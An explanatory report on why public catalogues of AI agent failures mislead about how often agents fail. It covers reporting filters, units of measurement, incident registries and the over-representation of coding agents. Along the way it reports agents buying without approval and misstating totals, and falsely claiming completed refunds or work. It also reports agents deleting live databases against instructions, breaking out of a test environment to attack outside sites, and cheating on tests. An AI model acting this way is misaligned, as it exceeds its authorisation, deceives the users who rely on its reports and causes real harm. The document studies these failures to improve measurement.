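# Sampling and reporting biases in what is known about deployed AI agent failures

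## What would it take to know how often deployed agents fail?

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that uses tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages, changing records and making payments. Companies use agents in their own work and offer them to customers, and individuals use them for shopping, email and bookings. The public learns about agent failures from news stories, security disclosures, posts by technical users and a few companies' own reports. Because these sources are far more likely to cover some kinds of failure than others, and seldom count the tasks that agents complete successfully, they are a fair guide to what can go wrong but a very poor guide to how often agents fail.

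### A dozen eggs

In February 2025 the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. According to his Washington Post article *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, ran into a $20 minimum order, and moved on to the delivery service Instacart, where Fowler had a saved credit card. Fowler left the computer, and a few minutes later he got an alert from the card's app. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 without being asked to, and a tip and fees had brought the bill to $31.43. Operator listed the purchase afterwards but gave the wrong total, $19.68.

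This purchase illustrates most of the vocabulary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions, and Operator's tool was the browser. A *tool call* is one action through a tool, such as pressing the checkout button. A *session* is one piece of work, from the request until the agent stops, so the whole egg purchase was one session made of many tool calls. OpenAI was both the *developer*, the company that makes the underlying model, and the *deployer*, the organisation that runs the agent or offers it to customers. These are often different companies.

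The session was a *failure*, meaning that the agent did not do what the user asked or did something it should not have done. A failure need not harm anyone. *Realized harm* is a consequence that a real party suffered, here $31.43. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from weaknesses that have only been demonstrated. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database, which is realized harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but no source documented a customer who lost any.

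An *incident* is a failure or attack that caused harm or nearly did, and that somebody recorded. The egg purchase is one, listed as Incident 1028 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. The entry, *OpenAI's Operator Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized $31.43 Transaction Despite Safety Protocol*, relies on one news report, Fowler's own.

*Exposure* is the amount of agent use in which a failure could have occurred. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) calls it the opportunity for harm to occur. For the egg purchase, it would be the number of sessions in which Operator had access to a saved payment method. Neither the article nor the catalogue entry gives that number.

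Fowler's article mentions seven other tasks that Operator tried that week. It booked a restaurant, made a meme and changed a Facebook setting. It found a cheaper internet plan, though it misread the price until Fowler asked again. It got a calendar date wrong, found nothing useful when doing web research and failed to negotiate with a customer service agent. In total, Operator failed at four of eight tasks, including the one failure that the catalogue entry covers. That 50 per cent is not a reliable estimate of Operator's failure rate either, because Fowler chose the tasks to try out the product for an article.

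### What a failure rate has to specify

A failure rate is failures divided by exposure. It means little unless the population, unit, period and rule for what counts as a failure are stated. Mengesha and colleagues have analysts complete a sentence that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count, and over what time. For the egg purchase, the result might be, "Among US subscribers' Operator sessions with access to a saved card, how many per month ended in a purchase the user had not approved?"

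The definition of what counts as a failure can more than double the failure rate. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a pre-release test in which the company ran the agent without its safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled the uses it expected. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The failure rate is 13% if all these errors count and 5% if only the last five do.

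The unit used to count failures matters even more. In a hypothetical month, 100 organisations each run two agent deployments, each deployment handles 1,000 sessions, and each session makes 20 tool calls. Of these sessions, 2,000 fail, each because of one bad call, and the failures occur in 150 of the deployments and 90 of the organisations.

| Unit | With a failure | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
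| Tool call | 2,000 | 4,000,000 | 0.05% |
| Session | 2,000 | 200,000 | 1% |
| Deployment | 150 | 200 | 75% |
| Organisation | 90 | 100 | 90% |

All four figures are correct. A company that sells agents would be tempted to quote the top row, and a company that sells monitoring would be tempted to quote the bottom row.

Converting one row into another requires knowing how the events cluster. In Anthropic's study, 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' software appeared to be irreversible actions, such as an email to a customer. (An irreversible action need not be a failure, but the same arithmetic applies to failures.) If each session had 20 calls, the share of sessions with at least one irreversible call could be anywhere from 0.8%, if those calls filled entire sessions, to 16%, if no session had more than one. In general, when a share *p* of calls has some property and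 each session has *k* calls, the share of sessions with at least one such call is between *p* and *kp*, capped at 100%. Anthropic could not narrow the range for these customers because it has no reliable way to link their separate requests into sessions.

Sampling by tool call also over-represents work that takes many steps, as Anthropic points out. Suppose 1,000 coding sessions of 100 calls each fail 10% of the time, and 1,000 email sessions of 5 calls each fail 2% of the time. The failure rate across all sessions is 6%. But about 95% of randomly sampled tool calls would come from coding sessions, so checking whether the session behind each call failed would give an estimate of 9.6%.

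A catalogue has a further problem, because what it holds is a product of three things:

recorded failures = exposure × failure rate × chance that a failure enters the record

A count of failures alone cannot separate these factors. Mengesha and colleagues give an example, from chatbots rather than agents, in which the first two moved in opposite directions. They estimate that US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which this could have happened rose from 4 million to 12 million. The number of harmful conversations therefore rose by two thirds, but their share of the conversations where harm was possible fell from 60% to 33%. The inputs are rough and mostly extrapolated from OpenAI's figures for its own product, but only a large error would reverse the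 direction.

### Six filters between a failure and a catalogue

Most of the distortion comes from the last factor in that product, the chance that a failure enters the record. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters a failure must pass through to appear in a public incident database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture by the database, and fit with its scope.

*Detection* means that the harm is noticeable and somebody notices it. Fowler's card sent an alert, but many failures give no such signal, and the agent itself may miss them. In the experiments in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit error from a tool as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded, so general suspicion probably accounts for part of the 58.8%.

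Agents sometimes report success when they have failed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 1,730 failed runs on a benchmark of simulated customer service. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, the agent's closing message claimed that it had completed an action, such as a refund, when it had not. The share was 3% in a telecom setting, where the simulated customer could check the result. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) covers 36 real AI incidents with verifiable public sources. Of these, 19 set off no monitoring alert and were found through audits, manual review or user complaints. All 36 eventually became public, so the share that set off no alert is probably higher among incidents that never surfaced.

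*Attribution* means that somebody recognises the harm as an AI failure. This took no effort with the eggs. But when an agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI discovered that the agent was its own only after investigating, according to Scientific American. That agent had broken out of OpenAI's testing environment. Tracing an agent that runs inside a customer's business would presumably be harder.

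*Recording* means that somebody writes the failure down and the record survives. If a support worker corrects an agent's wrong booking and closes the ticket as "booking changed", the failure goes unrecorded.

*Disclosure* means that the record reaches someone who reports it. Fowler, unlike most injured parties, wrote for a national newspaper. Fortune (2026) reported that no US law required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German wiki. The EU's AI Act does require developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the worst incidents. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. The Act does not require anyone to publish these reports.

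*Capture* means the database picks up the report. The AI Incident Database depends on contributors, most of whom submit articles they happen to read. *Scope* means the report fits the database's definition, which for the AI Incident Database requires an alleged harm or near harm. Fowler's wrong calendar date would have been hard to fit under that definition even if someone had submitted it.

The filters' pass rates multiply, because each applies only to the failures that got through the filter before it. Suppose there are 10,000 visible failures, such as an agent deleting a company's live data, and 10,000 quiet ones, such as an agent telling customers their refunds have gone through when they have not.

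| Filter | Visible: pass rate | Visible: remaining | Quiet: pass rate | Quiet: remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 10,000 | | 10,000 |
| Detection | 90% | 9,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| Attribution | 80% | 7,200 | 50% | 3,000 |
| Recording | 75% | 5,400 | 50% | 1,500 |
| Disclosure | 5% | 270 | 2% | 30 |
| Capture | 50% | 135 | 25% | 7.5 |
| Scope | 80% | 108 | 80% | 6 |

The numbers are invented. The detection rates loosely follow *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, which tested whether agents notice faulty tools, not whether people notice faulty agents. No filter favours visible failures by more than two and a half to one, and the last does not favour them at all. Yet the catalogue ends up with 108 visible failures and 6 quiet ones, and a reader who took it at face value would conclude that 95% of agent failures are visible. Quiet failures would have to be 18 times as common as visible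 ones for the catalogue to contain equal numbers of each. The result is also sensitive to small changes in disclosure rates. If the rate for quiet failures fell from 2% to 1%, the catalogue would contain 3 of them instead of 6, with no change in what the agents did.

Three names for this sort of error are common in the literature. *Selection bias* is the general term for error that arises when the observed cases differ systematically from the unobserved ones. *Reporting bias* is the part of it that arises because some failures are more likely than others to be reported, as with the data deletions and the refunds. *Survivorship bias* arises because only projects that lasted get described. For example, a firm that drops its agent after a bad month rarely writes a case study about it.

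### Tests have a denominator, catalogues have the real world

Developers and testing companies do publish failure rates with proper denominators. The security company Gray Swan, for example, publishes the results of its own tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In December 2026, the tracker showed that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. These rates describe scenarios that the testers wrote. Converting them into rates for deployed agents would require knowing how often real users create similar situations, and with what permissions and safeguards.

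Operator has both a published test result and a reported failure, but neither shows how often it failed in use. Two weeks before the egg purchase, OpenAI had reported that on 607 test tasks the agent asked for confirmation, on average, in 92% of the cases that called for it. It did not ask in the remaining 8% or so, and Fowler experienced the same kind of failure as a customer. The 92% depends on the tasks OpenAI chose, not on what subscribers were doing, so it cannot be used to work out how many purchases went through unapproved that month. The catalogue entry, unlike the test, involves a real customer and real money, but it does not count the sessions in which Operator shopped properly or asked first.

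Adding more entries would not fix this. Kumar and colleagues gathered 487 public records of agent-related events and say that no count in their paper estimates how common failures are. They also give a campaign or a coordinated advisory one record however many victims it had, so 487 is not a count of failures.

Crash data for self-driving cars have the same problem. In the United States, manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes to the federal regulator. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that these reports include no measure of exposure, and a fleet that drives more has more chances to crash. Kusano and colleagues made a better comparison by analysing 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver and comparing the crashes with a benchmark for human drivers. Such a comparison still requires the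 roads and driving conditions to match, and the mileage data came from Waymo, which had an interest in the result. For agents, the closest equivalent to miles is sessions, and the companies that build and run the agents hold the session logs.

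## Where does the public record of agent failures come from?

Outsiders don't have the session logs, so they rely on what others choose to publish. Three public catalogues collect this material. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 entries in mid-November 2026. The AI Incident Database had reached entry number 1618 by the end of July, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). The Agent Incident Registry had 487 records in early September. Part of the difference in size is because the first two cover all kinds of AI and the third covers only agents. Much of the rest comes from how each catalogue gets its entries.

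### Volunteers and editors

Sean McGregor began building the AI Incident Database in 2018 to give AI companies a shared record of failures like aviation's. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that companies and governments were also meant to contribute records, but that after eight years they mostly have not. So the editors still rely on volunteers, who mostly send in news articles.

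By mid-2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions. Mengesha and colleagues report that 4,932 of them, or 84%, came from 123 named contributors, and the rest from an unknown number of anonymous ones. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, had submitted 149. The outlets that submitters used most were the Guardian, the Verge and the New York Times, and all of the top eight publish mainly in English.

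With so few people involved, one person's curiosity can change what the database contains. In the spring of 2026, reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led Atherton to read the local press and then work backwards through earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 entries added to the database from May to July concern Kosovo. The category for agents and cybersecurity got 11, and at least three of those describe criminals using AI, not agents going wrong. Atherton warns against treating the batch as a measurement, which would suggest that AI causes more trouble in Kosovo than agents cause in the whole world. He adds that several agent incidents from late July missed the cutoff.

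Funding also limits the work. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes a tight budget and more than 5,000 reports annotated by hand. The database's operators are now seeking sponsors among companies that sell compliance and risk services, and offering them direct input into its development. Those companies have a commercial interest in AI incidents, though nothing suggests this has affected the entries so far.

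### Four days of news

The OECD monitor compiles news reports automatically and has no contributors, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into *incidents*, where AI led to harm, *hazards*, where it plausibly could, and unrelated news. They classify each event first from a summary and then article by article, and the event gets the most common label among its articles. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three articles, with preference for highly ranked outlets. The system then finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a model determines whether the new one belongs with any of them.

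This works well for sudden failures that get a lot of coverage. For example, the OECD's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives the model, the tool, the damage and the victims. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inside the coding tool Cursor, caused a 30-hour outage at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses.

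The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later ones are likely to appear as separate events. This is a bigger problem for stories that develop slowly, such as lawsuits and official inquiries, which usually take much longer than four days. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health department website. An entry about the breach is dated 10 November because the prime minister announced a new AI regulator in response that day. If the monitor also recorded the breach when it first became news, one failure has at least two entries.

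Mengesha and colleagues show how much duplicates and articles about general trends can inflate a count. They searched the monitor for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed the duplicates and trend articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. A search of the AI Incident Database, then a tenth of the monitor's size, found two individual cases for 2024 and six for 2025. The two searches used different filters, so the comparison is rough, but a larger catalogue does not necessarily contain more distinct events.

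The monitor also includes things that few people would call failures. Its entries for 9 and 10 November 2026 include a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years and a Norwegian decision to restrict data centres. Each counts as much towards the total as an entry from the same two days about Claude deleting a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later recovered. The OECD calls the monitor an "automated media discourse monitor". Its working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* accordingly tracks how media coverage shifts between topics and does not estimate how often AI systems fail.

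### A registry for agents

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry specifically for agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, including the existing incident databases, security advisories, researchers' write-ups, academic demonstrations, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needs a source that the team could retrieve and a verbatim quotation from it, and the team excluded another 52 leads that failed this test. Because the existing databases were among the sources, an event that appears in both the registry and the AI Incident Database does not have two independent confirmations as a result.

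The registry sorts its records into four classes by how the event came to light. *In the wild* means an observed attack or attempted attack. A *safety failure* is an event that no attacker triggered, such as the Replit agent's deletion of a live database. *Responsible disclosure* mostly means that somebody found and reported a weakness in a product, and a *research demonstration* is a researcher's own experiment.

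| Disclosure class | Records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The 38% at the bottom is an average of two very different groups. Attacks and safety failures nearly always involve realized harm, probably because the harm gets them noticed, while disclosures and demonstrations almost never do, because researchers try not to hurt anyone. The overall share therefore depends mainly on how many records of each kind the registry holds. If security researchers published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, with the same tiny share of harm, and nothing else changed, the registry would have 772 records, 189 of them with realized harm. The share would drop from 38% to 24% even though agents had become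 no safer.

The team declares a conflict of interest because its employer sells agent-security products. The paper gives the team's affiliation as Anaconda, and the registry's website belongs to the company Enkrypt AI. A seller of security products gains if agents look dangerous, which could have influenced which leads the team pursued and how it labelled them. One curator made or settled all the initial labels, and the second reviewer could see them, so there is no measure of how often two people would independently agree. The team planned a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not yet running when the data was frozen. To its credit, the team separates demonstrated weaknesses from harm that actually occurred, which makes the totals less alarming.

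### How far the 24% can move

For their main analysis, Kumar and colleagues keep only the records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. They exclude cases in which the AI was only the target of an attack or a person acted on its advice. They also exclude 44 records of robots and vehicles without generative AI, all but one of which involved realized harm. Of the remaining 336 records, 81 (24%) involved realized harm.

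A standard 95% interval around that figure runs from 20% to 29%, but it wrongly assumes that the 336 records are independent. Many come from the same website and reflect one author's interests and methods, so the team also resampled whole websites. They drew websites at random from the list, with repeats allowed, took all the records from each one, and calculated the share with realized harm. They did this 10,000 times. Some draws included the biggest website twice and others left it out, and the resulting interval was wider, from 15% to 38%.

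The biggest source is Embrace The Red, an independent security research site that supplied 75 of the 336 records. None of those 75 involved realized harm, so excluding them raises the share of records that did from 24% (81 of 336) to 31% (81 of 261). The ten largest sources together supplied just over half of the records but only 14 of the 81 cases of harm. Excluding all ten raises the share to 40% (67 of 166).

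None of these figures is a corrected estimate. The registry's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, states, "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked." The wide interval describes only how much the result depends on which publishers are in the collection, and it doesn't account for events that nobody published. The 24% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an agent failure causes harm, because removing ten websites raises it to 40%.

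### Does more autonomy mean more harm?

The registry also labels each record by how independently the AI acted. An *assistant* responds to a user's request, while an *approval-gated* agent needs a person to confirm important actions. A *semi-autonomous* agent takes several important steps by itself within an assigned task. A *fully autonomous* agent keeps running with nobody checking its actions as they happen. The share of records with realized harm is 8% for both assistants and approval-gated agents, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous agents.

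The data cannot support the conclusion that autonomy makes agents more harmful. Kumar and colleagues give a breakdown by disclosure class in an appendix that shows why. Each cell gives the number of records with realized harm out of all the records in that cell.

| Disclosure class | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
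| Safety failure | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Responsible disclosure | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| All records | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

The top two rows, attacks and safety failures, make up 8% of the assistant records, 8% of the approval-gated ones, 31% of the semi-autonomous ones and 56% of the fully autonomous ones. These percentages nearly match the shares with realized harm, since almost all the harm is in those two rows. Within them, harm does not rise steadily with autonomy. It occurred in 6 of 7 assistant records, 2 of 2 approval-gated, 40 of 52 semi-autonomous and 30 of 33 fully autonomous. The records differ across autonomy levels mainly in how they reached the registry. Most assistant records are weaknesses that researchers found, while most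 fully autonomous ones are things that went wrong in use.

The team also adjusted the full catalogue so that every autonomy group had the same mix of disclosure classes. The shares were then 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady increase. This adjustment is fragile because it relies on only a handful of attacks and safety failures for approval-gated agents.

The labels may add to the apparent link because they reflect what the AI did in the event rather than how its maker describes the product. An agent that is supposed to ask for approval, but skips that step and causes damage, would probably count as semi-autonomous. Operator's unapproved egg purchase could change category in this way.

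Autonomy may still make agents more dangerous, because an agent that nobody is checking has more chances to do damage before someone stops it. But testing this would require the number of sessions at each level of autonomy, ideally for similar tasks, and the registry doesn't include those numbers.

### What the catalogues leave out

If a confirmation step stops 990 out of 1,000 wrong purchases, the 990 are unlikely to become news, and a catalogue will contain at most a few of the other ten. The safeguard will then seem to fail every time. For 390 of the 487 records in the registry, the sources do not show whether a safeguard held. Kumar and colleagues therefore leave safeguards out of their statistics.

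Incident catalogues are designed for events with a date and a victim, so slow or widely spread harm is hard to record. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. It is unclear when the harm began or ended, or whether to count one incident or one for each family. A similar difficulty arises when a popular system makes the same small error for thousands of people. An agent that overpaid every supplier by 1% would be hard to catalogue for both reasons, even if it cost more than a deleted database. Mengesha and colleagues put slow, subtle and diffuse harms among those least likely to pass through the filters between a failure and an incident database.

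*Events outside the English-language press.* Kumar and colleagues searched in English and relied on the AI Incident Database's English summaries for some foreign events. They did not record the country or the language of the source, so nobody can use their registry to measure how many such events are missing. In AIAAIC, a comparable repository, Agarwal and Nene found that 424 of 905 incidents concerned the United States and 21 (about 2%) concerned India. Some of that difference must reflect where companies develop and use AI, but India's share looks far too low for a country of its size. Atherton's Kosovo search also suggests that foreign events are being missed, because the local press had reported the cases but they entered the database only after someone searched for them.

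The OECD monitor probably does better on this count. Its entries for two days in November came from Serbia, Türkiye, Bulgaria, South Korea and elsewhere, and it ranks news outlets within their own countries so that large foreign ones do not crowd out the rest. But it still depends on news stories, so it will miss a failure that a company deals with privately, whether in Sofia, Busan or San Francisco.

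### Why the catalogues are still worth having

A single well-documented record can show that a failure is possible outside the laboratory. Before the Replit deletion in July 2025, a company might have dismissed the idea that a coding agent would wipe a live database after being told to change nothing. Nine months later, PocketOS lost its database and backups while using a different tool. Two cases don't show how often this happens, but they are enough to justify keeping backups where an agent cannot reach them. For the same reason, aviation has long collected voluntary reports of mishaps and near misses. NASA, which runs the American system, says these reports cannot show how often such events occur.

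Researchers can also use records to find gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 test cases that pair 17 tools an agent might use with 62 attacks. In each case, an attacker has hidden instructions in the material a tool returns. The cases correspond to three of the registry's twelve kinds of system (enterprise assistants, browser agents and coding agents). An agent could pass all 1,054 and still delete a customer's data during a routine task with no attacker involved. The registry has 92 records of failures without an attacker, 87 of them with realized harm. Testing for such failures would mean varying the agent's workload and permissions, the state of the system it works on, and how the agent recovers from errors.

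The number of records should not determine which tests come first. The registry has more than twice as many responsible disclosures as safety failures, partly because security researchers publish so much. A developer who allocated testing time in the same proportions would be copying the researchers' priorities. Tests drawn only from the catalogues would also cover few quiet failures.

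## Are coding agents and technical users over-represented in the record?

Many of the best-known agent failures, including the database deletions at Replit and PocketOS, involve coding agents, which write and run software for their users. That would be unremarkable if most agent use were coding. One way to check is to compare coding's share of the record with its share of exposure:

over-representation ratio = share of records ÷ share of exposure

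Coding agents are over-represented if their share of recorded failures is larger than their share of agent use. The ratio of the first share to the second ranges from about 0.7 to more than 4, mostly because there are several defensible ways to measure agent use.

### Coding's share of the record

For *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), Wang, Alam and colleagues collected 253 agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Because they planned to re-create incidents offline, they kept only the 199 that they could verify and in which the agent's own action caused the harm. They then sorted these by setting.

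| Setting | Records |
|---|---|
| Coding | 67 |
| Developers' own evaluations | 30 |
| Add-on tools and extensions | 28 |
| Enterprise | 17 |
| Browser | 17 |
| Personal assistant | 15 |
| Payments and trading | 10 |
| Multi-agent | 8 |
| Customer-facing | 5 |
| Cloud operations | 2 |

Coding agents account for 34% of the records, but that share depends on which incidents are included and which agents count as coding agents. Excluding the 30 incidents from developers' own evaluations raises it to 40% (67 of 169). Programmers presumably use many of the add-on tools and cloud agents too, and counting all of those as coding raises the share further, to 57% (97 of 169).

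Coding's share is about as high among the 72 incidents that harmed somebody in actual use. In 23 of these, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database. Only four of the catalogue's 25 wrong-target incidents were outside coding, so at least 19 of the 23 must be coding incidents. By the same reasoning, at least five of the seven incidents in which the agent ignored an explicit instruction must be coding incidents. Coding agents therefore caused at least 24 of the 72, or a third.

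The balance between settings also reflects how Wang and colleagues searched. In the first round, eight AI searchers each searched one area of agent use for incidents, and dividing the areas differently might have produced a different mix. The team adds that its catalogue probably over-represents incidents that people write about.

Research based on GitHub, where many programmers store and discuss code, leans much further towards coding. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) started with 16,586 issues, which are public reports of problems with a project, and confirmed 547 safety failures. All 547 involve coding tools because they studied only those tools.

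Two other GitHub studies cover agents more generally. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, extracted 1,196 failures from 229 code repositories. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) covers 385 faults in 40 agent systems, with a warning that GitHub may not represent industrial or proprietary systems well. The agents in these two studies could be doing any kind of work, but the people who reported the faults were almost certainly developers. Such studies can therefore over-represent technical users even when the agent has nothing to do with coding.

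### Coding's share of agent use

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that software engineering made up nearly 50% of the 998,481 tool calls it had sampled from its public API, which customers' software uses to access its Claude models. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most.

The sample is large enough to keep chance error under half a percentage point, but it covers only one developer's models. Anthropic analysed its own coding agent, Claude Code, separately. Including that traffic would presumably raise coding's share. Coding sessions also tend to be long, so Anthropic's warning about work with many steps applies here too.

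Coding's share of tool calls can be much larger than its share of sessions. If half of 60,000 tool calls come from coding, and each coding session takes 60 calls while every other session takes 5, then the calls come from 500 coding sessions and 6,000 other sessions. Coding is half of the calls but only about 8% of the sessions. More generally, if coding makes up half of the calls and a coding session takes *r* times as many calls as any other, coding's share of sessions is 1/(1 + *r*).

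The figure of 60 tool calls per coding session is realistic. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 6,000 coding sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session. The figure of 5 is an assumption.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) counts agents rather than what they do. It surveyed people who build agents, recruited largely through the researchers' own professional networks and events. Of 69 deployed agents, 48% served technology, 44% finance and banking, and 42% corporate services. These shares overlap because one agent could belong to several of the 26 domains the survey found.

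These figures look very different from Anthropic's, in which finance has a very small share. One reason is that the survey gives every agent equal weight, even though 43% of the deployed agents in the study served hundreds of users and 26% served tens of thousands to more than a million a day. Another reason is that "technology" and "coding" are different categories. A software company's helpdesk agent might count as technology, and a bank's coding agent might count as finance.

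The percentages are also not shares of a whole, because the top three alone total 134%. Technology therefore received at most 36% of all the answers (48 out of 134), and less once the other 23 domains are included.

The table gives the ratio under each measure, with technology as a rough stand-in for coding in the last two rows.

| Exposure measure | Coding's share of exposure | Ratio in Wang and colleagues (34% coding) | Ratio in Al Hasan and Biswas (100% coding) |
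|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 50% | 0.7 | 2 |
| Sessions (60 calls against 5) | 8% | 4.4 | 13 |
| Deployed agents serving technology | 48% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Survey answers naming technology | at most 36% | at least 0.9 | at least 2.8 |

Coding is under-represented in the catalogue when measured by tool calls, but over-represented more than fourfold when measured by sessions. The session result does not depend heavily on the assumed 5 calls. It seems very likely that coding sessions take at least about twice as many calls as others, and that is enough to bring coding's share of sessions below 34%.

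The last column reflects a choice of subject. A study of coding tools can reasonably include only coding tools, but it would be a mistake to cite its findings as describing agents in general.

### The case that the record is roughly in proportion

The Decoder's headline *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* sums up one reading of Anthropic's data. If nearly half of what agents do is coding, one would expect roughly the share of coding records found in the catalogue, which is a third to a half. Customer-facing agents also fit this reading, since they account for 5 of the 199 records (2.5%) and customer service makes up no more than a few per cent of tool calls.

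There is also a good argument for measuring exposure in tool calls, since every command an agent runs is a chance to delete something. In the example above, suppose that each call has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining its session. The 500 coding sessions would then produce about 29 failures and the 6,000 others about 30. Coding would account for about half of the failures with 8% of the sessions, because its sessions contain more calls.

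Other failures do not build up in this way. An agent usually misunderstands a request once, at the start, however many calls follow. If that causes 1% of sessions of every kind to fail, coding produces 5 failures and everything else produces 60. Tool calls are therefore the better measure for destructive commands, and sessions for misunderstood requests.

A high ratio therefore does not prove reporting bias, because coding agents may fail more often per session. A ratio near 1 does not rule it out, because a low failure rate and a high reporting rate can cancel out. The proportional view is plausible for the total number of coding records, but determining whether coding failures are easier to see requires evidence about how people find and report them.

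### Why coding failures surface

Coding agents usually work with version control software such as git, which stores each saved change, so a developer can see which lines changed and restore the old ones. Developers can also run the code and see if it crashes, while a missing clause in a contract can go unnoticed until somebody needs it. Anthropic notes that software is comparatively easy to test and review, but that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort.

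These checks catch agents that misreport their work. Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which the agent departed from the developer's instructions or intentions and the developer pushed back. In 23% of these episodes, the agent misreported the status of its own work, for example by claiming a success it had not achieved. The developers noticed, presumably because they could look at the code, whereas a customer who is told that a refund is on its way can only wait for it.

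The study was possible because programmers publish so much. Most of the sessions came from chat histories that developers had left in public repositories, and the rest came from developers who had opted in to a logging tool. An insurer could hardly publish the conversations of its AI claims agent, because they would contain customers' medical details.

Programmers can also explain what went wrong in terms that others can check. Of the 199 incidents in Wang and colleagues, only 29 rely on news reports alone. The others have a more detailed source, such as a company's own analysis, a security advisory or the victim's account. Software engineers are much better placed to write these than most other people whose agents behave strangely.

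Still, plenty of coding failures leave no trace. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) is a developer's study of coding agents in the developer's own repository, based on saved changes, logs and audit reports. It omits minor mistakes the developer corrected in chat. Tang and colleagues likewise miss cases where a developer silently discarded the agent's work or fixed the code by hand. Even an expensive mistake can stay hidden for months. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a development dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month and duplicated other services. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for work that should have cost about $30.

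Publicly reported coding failures are also skewed toward severe ones. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of their 547 failures (60%) as high or critical severity. In Tang and colleagues' sessions, about 90% of the episodes wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. The two studies define failure and severity differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the gap is in the expected direction, because few people file a public bug report about a mistake they corrected in two minutes.

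Li and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared their GitHub failures with 397 from research papers. The GitHub failures were mostly about carrying out actions, with many problems in tools, interfaces and infrastructure. The papers put more emphasis on planning, reasoning and knowledge. The team cautions that this difference may reflect which failures are visible in each source. A developer can paste a tool's error message into a bug report, while a poor plan is harder to recognise and describe.

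Even if coding makes up roughly the right share of the record, dramatic failures are probably over-represented among the coding agent failures in it.
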